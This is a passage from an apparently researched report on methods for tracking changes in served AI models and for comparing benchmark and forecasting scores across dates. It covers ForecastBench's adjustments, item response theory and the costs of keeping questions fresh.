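In their main setup, they ask each service to continue 25 passages from Wikipedia, about ten times each. They measure the similarity of two continuations by counting the positions where both have the same token. The distance between the services is then

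average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

Suppose two answers from the same service match at 12 of 50 positions on average, but answers from different services match at only nine. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the services were identical, it would be close to zero. To check whether chance could explain a distance of six, the evaluator can pool the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance, repeating the split many times. If the services really differ, the original distance should be larger than nearly all of the recalculated ones.

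In trials on quantized models and models with a hidden statistical mark in their text, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. It was much less sensitive to the mildest quantization. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues checked 31 endpoints, each a version of Meta's Llama offered by one company, and found that 11 answered differently from the model Meta had published. They would have expected fewer than one false alarm by chance. Each check cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the team did not share the results with any provider before publication.

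Some differences were large. On the Wikipedia task, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5-Turbo was. But a large distance does not necessarily mean lower accuracy. On programming problems, distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps, partly because two services can both be wrong in different ways.

A service can pass the test even if it has changed, because the test covers only the prompts the evaluator tried. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which gives this warning, used the test to check companies that resell access to well-known models. One reseller's GPT-5 gave detectably different answers from the official service on mathematics and science questions.

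### Monitoring services every day

Running a full benchmark every few hours gets expensive quickly. One project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper method. They send the single letter "x" and record the probabilities of the most likely first tokens in the model's reply. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so they compare averages over many requests.

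They tested this method on 290 slightly altered copies of five small models. The table's middle column shows how often each method would rate a randomly chosen altered copy as more changed than an unaltered one.

| Method | Correct ratings | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 fixed algebra questions | 87.8% | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 67.0% | $146 |
| First-token probabilities | 91.5% | $0.14 |

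The margins of error for the first and last methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of the new one is its cost.

The team then checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with downloadable weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. It found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, compared with about six expected at the average rate.

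Nobody confirmed any of the 37. The researchers contacted four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply. The other two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

Only 23% of the working endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter provide these probabilities, so in 2026 Chauvin and colleagues developed a method that needs only the reply. They look for prompts where two possible first tokens are almost tied in probability. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that one token stops appearing. They found eight lasting changes among 53 endpoints in 23 days, including the Together AI switch. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, but this rate is not directly comparable with the earlier one because the method and the selection of endpoints differed.

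These methods are good at detecting changes but not at showing whether they matter. On one endpoint in the 2025 study, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software handles text. First-token checks can also miss changes that appear only later in an answer, such as a limit on its length.

### Faults that developers' own tests missed

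Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, affecting 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. The second sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. In the third, a bug in software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips could exclude the most likely next token.

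Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, in part because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The company wrote that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations" and promised to test its live systems continuously. A fault that affects few requests is hard to detect from an average score. If the wrong servers lowered accuracy by ten points, sending 16% of requests to them would lower the overall score by 1.6 points, and sending 0.8% would lower it by less than 0.1 points.

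Testing the wrong product can also hide a problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 to the software around the model. The company reduced the default amount of reasoning, a bug deleted earlier reasoning from some conversations, and a new instruction limited the length of answers. These changes affected the coding tool Claude Code and two related products, but not the direct service that researchers often use. Anthropic's first tests showed no effect from the length limit, but one evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop.

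Status pages seldom show whether a model's answers have become worse. OpenAI's 27 October notice, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), gave no cause in its first update. "Degraded performance" could mean slow or failed requests rather than worse answers, so evaluators should record failed requests separately from wrong answers.

### Using fixed and new questions together

Repeating the same questions helps reveal small changes in a model, but each test sends the questions to the model's developer, which may train a later version on them and so hide a real decline.

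New questions avoid this problem but add noise. To detect the fall from 80% to 76% as clearly as the paired test did, an evaluator would need about 2,100 new questions on each date instead of 500 repeated ones. The later set might also be harder, so the evaluator would need to adjust the scores before comparing them.

An evaluator could combine the two in a weekly test:

1. Run a cheap first-token check every day, and start the full test early if it detects a change.
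2. Ask 500 private, fixed questions with the same settings, through the product that people actually use.
3. Ask 200 new dated questions, and give the same questions to a downloaded model running on the evaluator's own computer.

The downloaded model cannot change, so the evaluator tracks how far the service scores above it. As in the earlier comparisons with a second model, this accounts for questions getting harder.

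| Score on fixed questions | Lead on new questions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The service has become worse at these tasks |
| Steady or rising | Falls | Leaked questions may be hiding a decline |
| Rises | Steady | The service may have trained on the fixed questions |
| Falls | Steady | The decline may be too small for the new questions to detect, or limited to the topics of the fixed ones |

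The new questions would take longer to give a clear result. If the service and the downloaded model differ on a quarter of them, the change in the lead between two weeks has a standard error of about five points. Comparing the 12 weeks before a suspected change with the 12 weeks after it would reduce this to about 1.4 points, small enough to detect a four-point fall.

The evaluator should keep the full text of every answer, not just the scores. If accuracy suddenly falls, rescoring the old and new answers with the formatting removed can show whether the service has lost an ability or only changed how it formats its answers.

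## Putting scores from different dates on one scale

An unchanged model run on the evaluator's own computer can show whether questions have become harder from month to month. This stops working over several years because the model's knowledge becomes outdated. The evaluator may then have to compare forecasters who have no questions in common, and a raw score reflects both a forecaster's ability and the difficulty of the questions. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in forecasting scores.

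### Separating ability from difficulty

The simplest approach is to assume that ability and difficulty add up:

score = forecaster effect + question effect + error

A two-way fixed effects model has one effect for each forecaster and one for each question. Statisticians estimate all the effects together by finding the values that best fit the scores. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a good forecaster has a low effect and a hard question has a high one.

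This works only if shared questions connect all the forecasters. Two forecasters with no questions in common can be linked through a third that shares some with each of them, or through a longer chain. The evaluator also has to choose a reference point, because adding 0.01 to every forecaster effect and subtracting 0.01 from every question effect would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so only differences between forecasters can be interpreted.

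Suppose a group of people answered one set of questions, model N answered a later set, and model M answered both:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.08 | |
| Model M | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Model N | | 0.09 |

N's raw score is 0.01 worse than the humans' score. But M scored 0.02 worse on set 1 than on set 2, which suggests that set 1 was 0.02 harder. N would therefore have scored about 0.11 on set 1, which is 0.03 worse than the humans.

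This estimate is wrong if M's knowledge became more outdated between the two sets. Suppose M would have scored 0.08 on set 2 with up-to-date knowledge. Set 1 would then be 0.04 harder than set 2, N would have scored 0.13 on it, and the gap would be 0.05. M's outdated knowledge made the newer questions look harder than they were, which made N look better. A company that changes M without changing its name can cause the same kind of error in either direction.

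If the company withdrew M before set 2, nothing connects the humans' scores to N's. The scores would fit equally well whether N was much better or much worse than the humans, and determining which would require a further assumption.

Chains also add noise. If each of the four scores in the table has an independent standard error of 0.005, the estimated gap of 0.03 has a standard error of 0.01. With three models in the chain instead of one, the standard error would be about 0.014.

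### How much the choice of link matters

Murphy's results make it possible to try this on real systems. He tested his forecasting system, BLF, on two sets of ForecastBench questions, from 26 October and 9 November 2025. He compared it with forecasts that other teams had submitted at the time, and with a baseline that used market prices and historical frequencies but no language model. xAI's Grok 4.20 had answered only the October set, and Lightning Rod Labs' Foresight-32B only the November set. The scores are on the Brier Index, where higher is better.

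| | October set | November set |
|---|---|---|
| BLF | 71.9 | 74.9 |
| Cassi AI's system | 71.0 | 70.8 |
| Baseline | 69.0 | 70.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 70.5 | |
| Foresight-32B | | 69.3 |

Grok's raw lead over Foresight is 1.2 points. With Cassi's system as the link, the lead is 1.0 points, because Grok trails that system by 0.5 points and Foresight trails it by 1.5. The lead is 3.0 points with the baseline as the link and 4.2 with BLF.

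If the effects of ability and difficulty on scores were additive, all three links would give the same result apart from chance. Chance may well explain the disagreement, since each set had only 100 market questions and 100 dataset questions. BLF's result may also be less reliable as a link because it came from a backtest. Murphy's checks found later information in about 1.5% of the search results BLF used. An evaluator with only one link would not have seen the disagreement.

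### ForecastBench's two adjustments

ForecastBench has the same problem on a much larger scale, with hundreds of entries that answered different rounds. Its adjusted score for a question, as Murphy writes it out, is

adjusted score = Brier score − question's difficulty + average difficulty

For market questions on the Tournament board, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market's probability on the day forecasts were due. Suppose the market's probability for an event was 70%, a system's forecast was 80%, and the event happened. The system's Brier score is 0.04 and the question's difficulty is 0.09, so the system beat the market, with a difference of −0.05. ForecastBench then adds the average difficulty of all market questions, which was about 0.077 in August 2026, for an adjusted score of about 0.027.

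Every market question has a price, so ForecastBench can use the market to link all the rounds and doesn't need a chain of models. On the 57 market questions from the superforecasters' round that had resolved by August, the market's Brier score was 0.100, so their questions were harder than average. The adjustment raised the superforecasters' Brier Index on these questions from 71.2 to the published figure of 75.6.

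Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty with the two-way model, using the scores of many forecasters. It does the same for market questions on the Baseline board. Dominus reports the institute's reasoning that models on that board have no tools, so the market price is not a suitable standard for them.

Using the market as a link assumes the market is equally accurate every year. If traders have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps by using AI, recent questions will seem easier than they are and recent systems will be rated too low.

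The market adjustment also assumes that when a question is harder for the market, it is harder for everyone by the same amount. Dominus checked this with 423,396 forecasts and found that when the market's Brier score rose by 0.10, the average forecaster's rose by only about 0.067. ForecastBench subtracts the full 0.10, so an average forecaster looks about 0.033 better on the harder question, which is almost twice the superforecasters' lead over the market.

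The effect is smaller for strong forecasters, and the superforecasters' questions were not concentrated where it matters most. When Dominus reweighted the superforecasters' results to match the full mix of market questions, their lead over the market changed only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. This flaw in the adjustment therefore does not explain how the superforecasters compare with the best AI systems, though it could affect weaker entries that answered unusually hard or easy rounds.

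### Simulations, ageing models and the 50-day wait

The institute tested its adjustment on simulated data, where it knew the true ranking of the forecasters. According to Dominus, the adjusted ranking had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true one, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores. Two other scores that compare forecasters with a reference, Metaculus's Peer Score and a version of the Brier Skill Score, reached 0.81 and 0.78. Some of the simulations used questions whose difficulty for the market differed more than usual from their difficulty for the forecasters.

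This is good evidence that adjusting is better than not adjusting. It is weaker evidence about parity between AI systems and people, because a method can put forecasters in nearly the right order and still get the gaps between them wrong. A simulation also tests only the problems its designers thought to include.

ForecastBench stops using a model to estimate question difficulty once the model is more than a year past its training cutoff, to reduce the effect of outdated knowledge on the estimates. A shorter limit would reduce this effect further but leave fewer models to connect one round with the next.

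Models still age somewhat within the year. Zhang and Stadie found that models' forecasts get worse as questions move further past their cutoffs. If ageing made each new group of questions look 0.003 harder than it was, a chain of four links would make the newest models look 0.012 better compared with people tested at the start. That is most of the 0.017 gap between superforecasters and the best AI systems in early 2026. The real error is probably smaller, because dataset questions include the current value and so depend less on recent knowledge. This error does not affect market questions on the Tournament board, because their difficulty comes from the market price.

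New entries also must wait 50 days before joining the main ranking. GPT-5, for example, first took part on 31 August 2025 and was due to appear on 20 October. The institute chose this period after studying how quickly rankings settle. Dominus reports that the rankings on market questions level off at a correlation of about 0.8 to 0.9, and that about 70% of the systems in the top quarter after 50 days stay there.

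Many ForecastBench questions have not resolved when a system's first score is published. Some run for years, so that score mostly reflects forecasts over a few weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute adds a system to the preliminary board even sooner, once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, which typically takes about ten days.

### The dispute over the 2024 human forecasts

All of ForecastBench's comparisons with superforecasters rely on a single round in July 2024. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds acknowledged in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (January 2026) that those superforecasters had no questions in common with the latest models. Even GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, shared none with them. Bastani and colleagues described that comparison as "fully extrapolated through intermediate models".

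The institute's July argument for likely parity depends on the adjustment making scores from different dates comparable. The institute puts parity on dataset questions about two months earlier, in May 2026.

Good Judgment objects that this compares AI systems that keep improving with people who made their forecasts two years ago. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but the institute itself accepts that the extrapolation gets less reliable over time.

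A fixed human score is useful for measuring how much AI systems have improved, because the reference doesn't move. But the age of the human forecasts matters for the claim that AI now matches people. The link to 2024 may be wrong, and people may have improved too, for instance by using AI.

Good Judgment's other complaints would remain even if the link were perfect. The superforecasters answered many questions in a short time, mostly alone and with little chance to update their forecasts. Good Judgment says an average of about eight people answered each question, while even its basic commissioned forecasts use at least 16 people, who can share information and revise their forecasts. It cites earlier research in which teams of forecasters consistently beat individuals. It also points out that AI developers now know the formats and sources of the dataset questions and can prepare for them,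 while the superforecasters were seeing them for the first time.

These objections concern which human performance AI should have to match. The institute's result is about the median of quick individual forecasts. A well-organized team would probably do better, but nobody has measured how much better on ForecastBench's questions.

### A falling score from unchanged forecasts

The superforecasters' published Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 by August, although their forecasts had not changed. Dominus traced the fall to the average difficulty that ForecastBench adds back to every score.

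| | 9 April | 10 August |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' Brier score minus the market's | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Average difficulty of market questions | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Adjusted Brier score | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Published Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

The average difficulty rose by 37% in four months. This may be because easier questions tend to resolve first, so the average rises as slower ones resolve.

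The change cannot by itself reverse a ranking, because ForecastBench adds the same amount to every entry's score. A new version of Cassi's system passed the superforecasters on 29 June because its score relative to the market was better than theirs.

Published scores from different dates can still be badly misleading. The best AI score on market questions rose by nearly five points between April and August after adjusting for difficulty, but the published scores, 75.8 and 76.6, show a gain of less than one. The April score corresponds to a Brier score about 0.002 worse than the market's, and the same performance would have earned an index of about 71.8 at August's average difficulty. A graph of the published scores would also show the superforecasters getting worse, although their performance was fixed.

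Gaps between entries change too, because the index uses a square root. The superforecasters were 4.0 points above the market's score in April and 3.3 points above it in August, even though the forecasts were the same on both dates.

The simplest solution is to publish the difference from the market's Brier score, which stays the same unless more of an entry's questions resolve. Anyone using the index should compare only scores from the same day, including scores republished by sites such as Epoch AI, which takes its ForecastBench scores from the public leaderboard. Researchers who use the leaderboard's history could also mistake one measure for another, because the file contained Brier scores until 4 March 2026 and Brier Index values after that date, under the same column names.

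### Why the projected parity date moved

The switch to the Brier Index also moved the projected parity date from March to May 2027, a shift that Kučinskas and colleagues call an artifact of fitting a straight line. An example with simple numbers shows how it happens. Suppose the best AI system's Brier score has improved by exactly 0.015 a year:

| | Two years ago | One year ago | Now | Superforecasters |
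|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Brier Index | 63.5 | 65.6 | 67.9 | 70.7 |

On the Brier score, the remaining gap of 0.017 would take just under 14 months to close. On the index, the same progress speeds up, from 2.1 points in the first year to 2.3 in the second. A straight line through the index values rises about 2.2 points a year, which is too slow for future years, and it reaches the superforecasters' level after just over 15 months. Both projections use the same information.

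Kučinskas and colleagues found no strong evidence that progress is more linear on one scale than on the other. Their 95% intervals run from February 2026 to January 2028 on the Brier score and from April 2026 to May 2028 on the index, so a two-month shift is minor. The intervals also assume that progress is linear, and the fitted line is based on a small number of leading models over about two years.

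The projection had already moved by more than this for other reasons. In January, Bastani and colleagues projected parity in November 2026, also using Brier scores.

### Other ways to link scores

Evaluators have several alternatives to ForecastBench's adjustments. Each needs something to stay constant while the models change.

| Method | What connects the dates | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Item response theory | Questions that both older and newer models answered | Each shared question stays equally hard |
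| Epoch Capabilities Index | Models tested on both older and newer benchmarks | A single general ability explains most of the scores |
| Bradley–Terry ranking | Agents that take part in several rounds | Each agent's strength stays the same |
| Retesting people | A human group that answers each season's new questions | The human groups are equally good each season |

**Item response theory** comes from school and university testing, where different classes may take different versions of an exam. In a common form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

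1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

Suppose an older model answers 73% of an old set correctly and 50% of a new set, and *a* is 1 for every question. The new set is then one unit harder. If a newer model scores 73% on the new set, its ability is one unit higher than the older model's, and it should score about 88% on the old set. A two-way model that added percentages would predict 96%. The item response estimate is lower because the same gain in ability adds fewer percentage points near the top of the scale.

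If a newer model has memorized the answers to the shared questions, the calculation overestimates its ability. It also overestimates the difficulty of the new questions, because the model does worse on them than its inflated ability estimate predicts. Keeping the shared questions private reduces this risk, as does checking whether any of them suddenly became easier for newer models relative to the rest.

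A person's average Brier score depends on which events they choose to forecast. *An IRT forecasting model* addresses this problem by extending item response theory to probability forecasts. It estimates each forecaster's expertise together with each event's difficulty and discrimination, which puts forecasters who chose different events on one scale.

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies a similar curve to whole benchmarks. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and each model has one capability score. If some models took both an old benchmark and a newer, harder one, the index can compare a 2023 model that took only the old benchmark with a model that took only the newer one. The scale has no natural unit, so the index's makers must choose where it starts and how large one point is.

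A single score can hide changes in what models are good at. If most new benchmarks test programming and developers concentrate on programming, the index can rise quickly while other abilities hardly change. Contamination also affects the index, because many benchmarks are fixed and public. A rolling test's difficulty changes with its questions, so each version would have to count as a separate benchmark.

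*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which asks models to forecast events in simulated worlds, uses the index as an outside check by measuring how closely its scores correlate with the index. A high correlation is reassuring, but many tests would probably show one, since newer models tend to do better on almost any test.

The same paper also shows why evaluators cannot avoid the linking problem just by choosing questions with a convenient spread of difficulty. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 10% of the time, but the evaluator picks cases whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. On these cases, a forecaster who knows the usual rate and always answers 10% will do worse than one who always answers 50%. *ForecastBench-Sim* corrects for its selection by weighting each chosen question according to how many similar candidates it represents, though the weights hardly changed the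 models' ranking.

**A Bradley–Terry ranking** uses only who did better on the same questions. FutureX, the test of web-searching agents, runs weekly rounds and also publishes an overall ranking that covers eight weeks. In a Bradley–Terry model of such results, each agent has a strength *s*, and the probability that agent A beats agent B is

*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

If model A beats model B on 60% of the questions they share, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If B beats model C equally often in another week, the odds of A beating C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or about 69%, even if A and C were never tested in the same week. Difficulty cancels out because the two models in each comparison answer the same questions.

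The model gives each agent a constant strength over the eight weeks, although the agent's developer may improve it and the company behind its underlying AI model may update that too. It also leaves out the size of each win, so an agent that is slightly closer to the truth on most questions but badly wrong on a few can rank above one with a better average score. The two measures disagreed in this way about people and bots in Metaculus's spring tournament.

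Averaging weekly ranks is simpler, but the result depends on which agents take part. Chai and colleagues report that their system had the best average rank on FutureX over four consecutive weeks and was first in the eight-week ranking on 17 June 2026. Third place counts the same among five agents as among 50, although it is much harder to achieve among 50. Eight-week rankings from June and December also can't be compared directly unless some unchanged agents take part in both.

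**Retesting people** each season, as Metaculus does in FutureEval, gives the most direct comparison between AI and humans in that season. The bots' score relative to the people can then show change between seasons without an estimate of question difficulty.

Measuring bots' progress by the gap between them and human forecasters requires the human groups to be equally good every season. If Metaculus recruited stronger forecasters, or if the same people began to use better AI tools, bots could improve without closing the gap. Evaluators could check for this by having some of the same people return each season and asking everyone to record which tools they used. They could also include an unchanged model as a second reference, although its knowledge would become outdated.

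ForecastBench's new human round, planned for fall 2026, would test how well its statistical link has worked. The institute does not appear to have published any results by early December. Once enough of the questions resolve, the institute can compare AI systems with people on the same questions and check the measured gap against the one its adjusted scores predicted. If the adjusted scores predicted no gap and the superforecasters turned out to be ahead by 0.02, either the link was wrong by about that much or the new group is better than the 2024 group. Bringing back some of the original 39 superforecasters would help show which explanation is right.

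## What it costs to keep the questions new

New superforecaster rounds would help check ForecastBench's scores, but skilled people are often the most expensive part of a time-stamped test. Karger and colleagues asked superforecasters only about single events because the forecasters' time was too expensive to spend on questions that combine two events. Software can do other parts of the work very cheaply. The total cost depends on how evaluators write and check the questions, run the models and grade the answers, and on how long they wait for results.

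### Experts and prizes

First Proof takes a lot of experts' time. On 8 and 9 October 2026, thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University to grade five AI systems' work on ten problems. That is 60 days of expert time, or six per problem. The First Proof announcement does not list any fees for the reviewers or problem writers. If each reviewer charged $500 a day, grading alone would cost $30,000.

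Running the AI systems cost much less:

| | Second batch | Third batch | Correct in third batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | $3,200 | $1,888 | 9 of 10 |
| OpenAI model tested directly | $117 | $36 | 7 of 10 |
| Humanize | Did not take part | About $2,000 | 0 of 10 |

In the third batch, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra for an extra $1,852, or $926 for each additional correct answer.

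First Proof's funders include DARPA (a US military research agency), Google.org and two philanthropic funds. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models it tests, also gave unrestricted donations. Blind grading makes it harder for such donations to influence the scores.

Metaculus uses prizes to attract bots. Metaculus (2026) offers $50,000 for each seasonal tournament of 300 to 500 questions, or roughly $100 to $167 per question. It also runs MiniBench, a two-week tournament with about 60 questions and $1,000 in prizes, or about $17 per question. Software writes and resolves all the MiniBench questions, and Metaculus expects the results to be slightly noisier.

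According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), prizes total $175,000 a year. That does not include pay for staff or for the professional forecasters who answer some of the questions, or the model credits that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donate. Metaculus does not give the professionals' fees in either announcement. The $532,400 grant described in Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus forecasting tournaments* would cover about three years of prizes at that rate.

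### Running the models

The cost of a single forecast varies more than a thousandfold, mainly with the model and how much research it does.

*Foresight Arena* (2026), which tests AI agents on prediction-market questions, estimates a model cost of $0.02 to $0.30 for a round of about seven questions, or at most about four cents per question. In the backtest *OracleProto* (2026), 27 setups each answered 300 questions three times for a total of $949.50, which is also about four cents per forecast.

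At the expensive end, Ye and colleagues paid $5.85 per forecast for GPT-5.5 when it researched each question from scratch on every date. Letting it keep notes from earlier dates reduced this to $3.90, with no clear change in accuracy. Notes cut the cost per forecast by 8% to 33% across all five commercial models they tested. At these prices, 1,000 forecasts would cost about $40 with the *OracleProto* setups and $3,900 with GPT-5.5 using notes.

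The *OracleProto* figure excludes searches and checks for later information, which can be a large part of a backtest. In one accounting period, the system made 333,009 requests to its leakage filter and only 84,188 to the forecasting models.

### Automation that depends on grants

ForecastBench is largely automated, and its nightly updates and fortnightly rounds need only what Bastani and colleagues call "minimal manual input". The original version drew on a bank of 6,435 single-event questions, and a small language model removed the poor ones. Karger and colleagues limited each round to 1,000 questions partly so that teams with little money could take part.

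Staff and human surveys still cost money. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute forecasting benchmark* records a $100,000 grant for work on a benchmark with an outside research group. Its *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* lists an award of $10.08 million over three years, dated February 2025. That award supports the whole institute, and neither figure shows what ForecastBench costs to run.

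Karger and colleagues have funding for ForecastBench until at least mid-2027. If nobody renews it, they promise only to keep the existing data online. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, announced in February 2026 that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund (see its *Request for Proposals*). The fund closed on 30 March, but Coefficient Giving still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, so ForecastBench may well get more money.

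### Questions written and resolved by AI agents

ForecastBench's software copies questions from markets or fills in templates. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write more varied questions and later find the answers. The system works as follows:

1. It collects 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, along with forecasts of large US companies' revenue.
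2. An agent searches the web and suggests up to seven rough questions for each text.
3. Another agent adds exact dates, definitions and a source for the answer.
4. Further agents rate each question's quality, clarity and ease of resolution. Only questions with the top rating on all three go through.
5. Software removes duplicates.

Between 27 September and 2 October 2025, this process produced 14,073 candidate questions, of which 1,499 were kept. In January 2026, three agents using Gemini 3 Pro looked up each outcome. Their answers differed on 131 questions, which went to a fourth agent using Claude Opus 4.5.

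An expert checked 100 randomly chosen resolutions and found four errors. Two outcomes were wrong, and the system should have cancelled two other questions because the necessary data was unavailable. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9% (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%).

They also estimate that 3.9% of the questions needed cancelling, compared with about 8% at Metaculus, and conclude that their system does better. But the interval around their estimate runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the two rates could be the same. Outside forecasters who rated 149 of the questions accepted about 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

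Resolution errors matter most for good forecasters. Suppose a model gives 90% to the true outcome of every question, for a Brier score of 0.01. If the evaluator records 2% of the outcomes wrongly, the model's score worsens to 0.026. A model that makes the same mistakes as the resolver could gain from them. Gemini 3 Pro was the main resolver and the best forecaster in the study, with a score of 0.134 against 0.149 for GPT-5. Shared mistakes are unlikely to explain that whole gap if only about 2% of the outcomes were recorded wrongly.

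The main saving is in labor. Even with AI help, the expert needed an average of 13 minutes to resolve a question carefully, so resolving all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours. The study gives no dollar cost for the agents. FutureSearch calls them expensive in *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, but says that writing these questions costs far less than forecasting them at an expert level. Longterm Wiki's *FutureSearch — Forecasting Question Automation* lists a $356,000 grant to the company in May 2025 for this kind of research. If all of it went to this study, the cost would be about $240 per question, but much of the money would have paid for development that the company wouldn't need to repeat.

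### What automation does to the mix of questions

Automation changes which questions a test contains. Bosse and colleagues started mostly from news, so their set had more questions about current affairs than about science and technology. Regulation and policy made up 22.5% of the set, and diplomacy over the war in Gaza another 8.1%. The next year's news would produce a different mix of topics, and a resulting shift in scores could be mistaken for a change in the models.

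Requiring that an AI agent be able to resolve every question probably narrows the mix of questions further. Bosse and colleagues found that agents have trouble with searchable databases, long PDF files and obscure events that did not happen. If the filter works, it removes many such questions, and a test could then miss the subjects on which AI systems are weakest.

Automatically generated questions can also have patterns that make them easier to guess. Questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved to no. Overall, 29% of the questions resolved to yes, but the models' average forecasts gave yes a probability of 37% to 42%. A developer could improve a model's score by teaching it to give lower probabilities, without making it better at judging individual events.

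### How many questions a test needs

Automatic writing is attractive because small changes in ability take a great many questions to detect. Suppose a model answers about half the questions correctly, and an evaluator wants to detect a difference of three percentage points between two separate periods. A standard formula gives the number of questions needed in each period:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.03² ≈ 4,400

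The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The 0.5 × 0.5 is the variance of a right-or-wrong answer at 50% accuracy, and the 2 accounts for noise in both scores.

Most tests would need years to collect that many:

| Test | New questions per month | Time to collect 4,400 |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | About 1,080 | 4 months |
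| LiveBench, at its planned rate | About 170 | 2 years |
| MiniBench | About 130 | 3 years |
| Metaculus's seasonal tournaments | 75 to 125 | 3 to 5 years |
| LiveCodeBench, March 2024 to April 2025 | About 50 | 7 years |
| First Proof | About 3 | Over 100 years |

The comparison is only approximate for forecasting tests, which score probabilities instead of right and wrong answers. FutureSearch estimates that it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one.

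Detecting a larger difference takes far fewer questions, about 390 in each period for a ten-point difference. Giving two models the same questions also reduces the number needed. If 20% of the questions are ones that only one model gets right, about 1,700 shared questions are enough to detect a three-point difference.

The system Bosse and colleagues built could produce 4,400 questions in about three runs of six days each. But the formula assumes that the answers are independent, and questions from the same weeks often depend on the same events. A US government shutdown, for example, could affect dozens of them. The formula also assumes that both sets are equally hard. If the later set is three points harder, collecting more questions will make the estimate of change more precise but leave it off by three points.

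### Waiting for the results

First Proof began its October tests on the 2nd and published the results on the 14th. Forecasting tests take longer because the events have to happen before the forecasts can be scored. ForecastBench waits 50 days before adding a system to its main ranking. Bosse and colleagues finished writing their questions on 2 October 2025 and finished resolving them on 22 January 2026, 16 weeks later.

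Metaculus opened its spring season on 5 January 2026, according to its *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series Spring 2026* (2026). Most questions were due to resolve by 8 May, but Metaculus allowed until the end of the month for late sources.

A better model may come out during the wait. Google released Gemini 3 Pro after Bosse and colleagues had done the web research for their forecasts. They had saved that research, so they gave it to Gemini and told the model it was still October. Reusing research saves time and money, but it tests only a model's ability to judge evidence, not to find it. It also works only if the model's training data contains none of the outcomes.

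### Sources and tests that stop

A test can lose its supply of questions if a source changes its rules. The terms of Manifold and Metaculus forbid redistributing their questions, so Karger and colleagues had to get special permission. The two sites supplied 55% of the market questions in the original bank (1,127 of 2,060).

A source can also stay open while its data changes. ACLED, the database behind ForecastBench's questions on political violence, lost access to an important source in Cameroon for April and August 2025, and again from October 2025 onward. ACLED says that source accounts for about 18% of its Cameroon data for the period covered. Suppose a question asks whether riots next month will exceed the past average. If riots rise by 10% but 18% of the reports are missing, the database will show a fall of about 10%, and the question will resolve incorrectly.

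Programming tests need upkeep even when nobody adds questions. A task based on a real software project can stop working when a package it needs changes or disappears. SWE-bench-Live reduces this risk by saving the software setups its tasks need, but someone has to store and maintain them.

Problems can also become too easy. ProofCouncil's score of nine out of ten in October leaves First Proof little room to show further progress unless the problems get harder. FutureSearch describes its own type of forecasting test as "impossible to saturate". There will always be new events to forecast, but some depend partly on chance. Once the best systems all estimate the probabilities of those events well, their scores will stop improving.

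Some tests stop getting new questions, as LiveCodeBench's public set did after April 2025. One project that monitored deployed models ended because of a cost of only $5 a day.

### Refreshing less often, keeping questions private and reusing them

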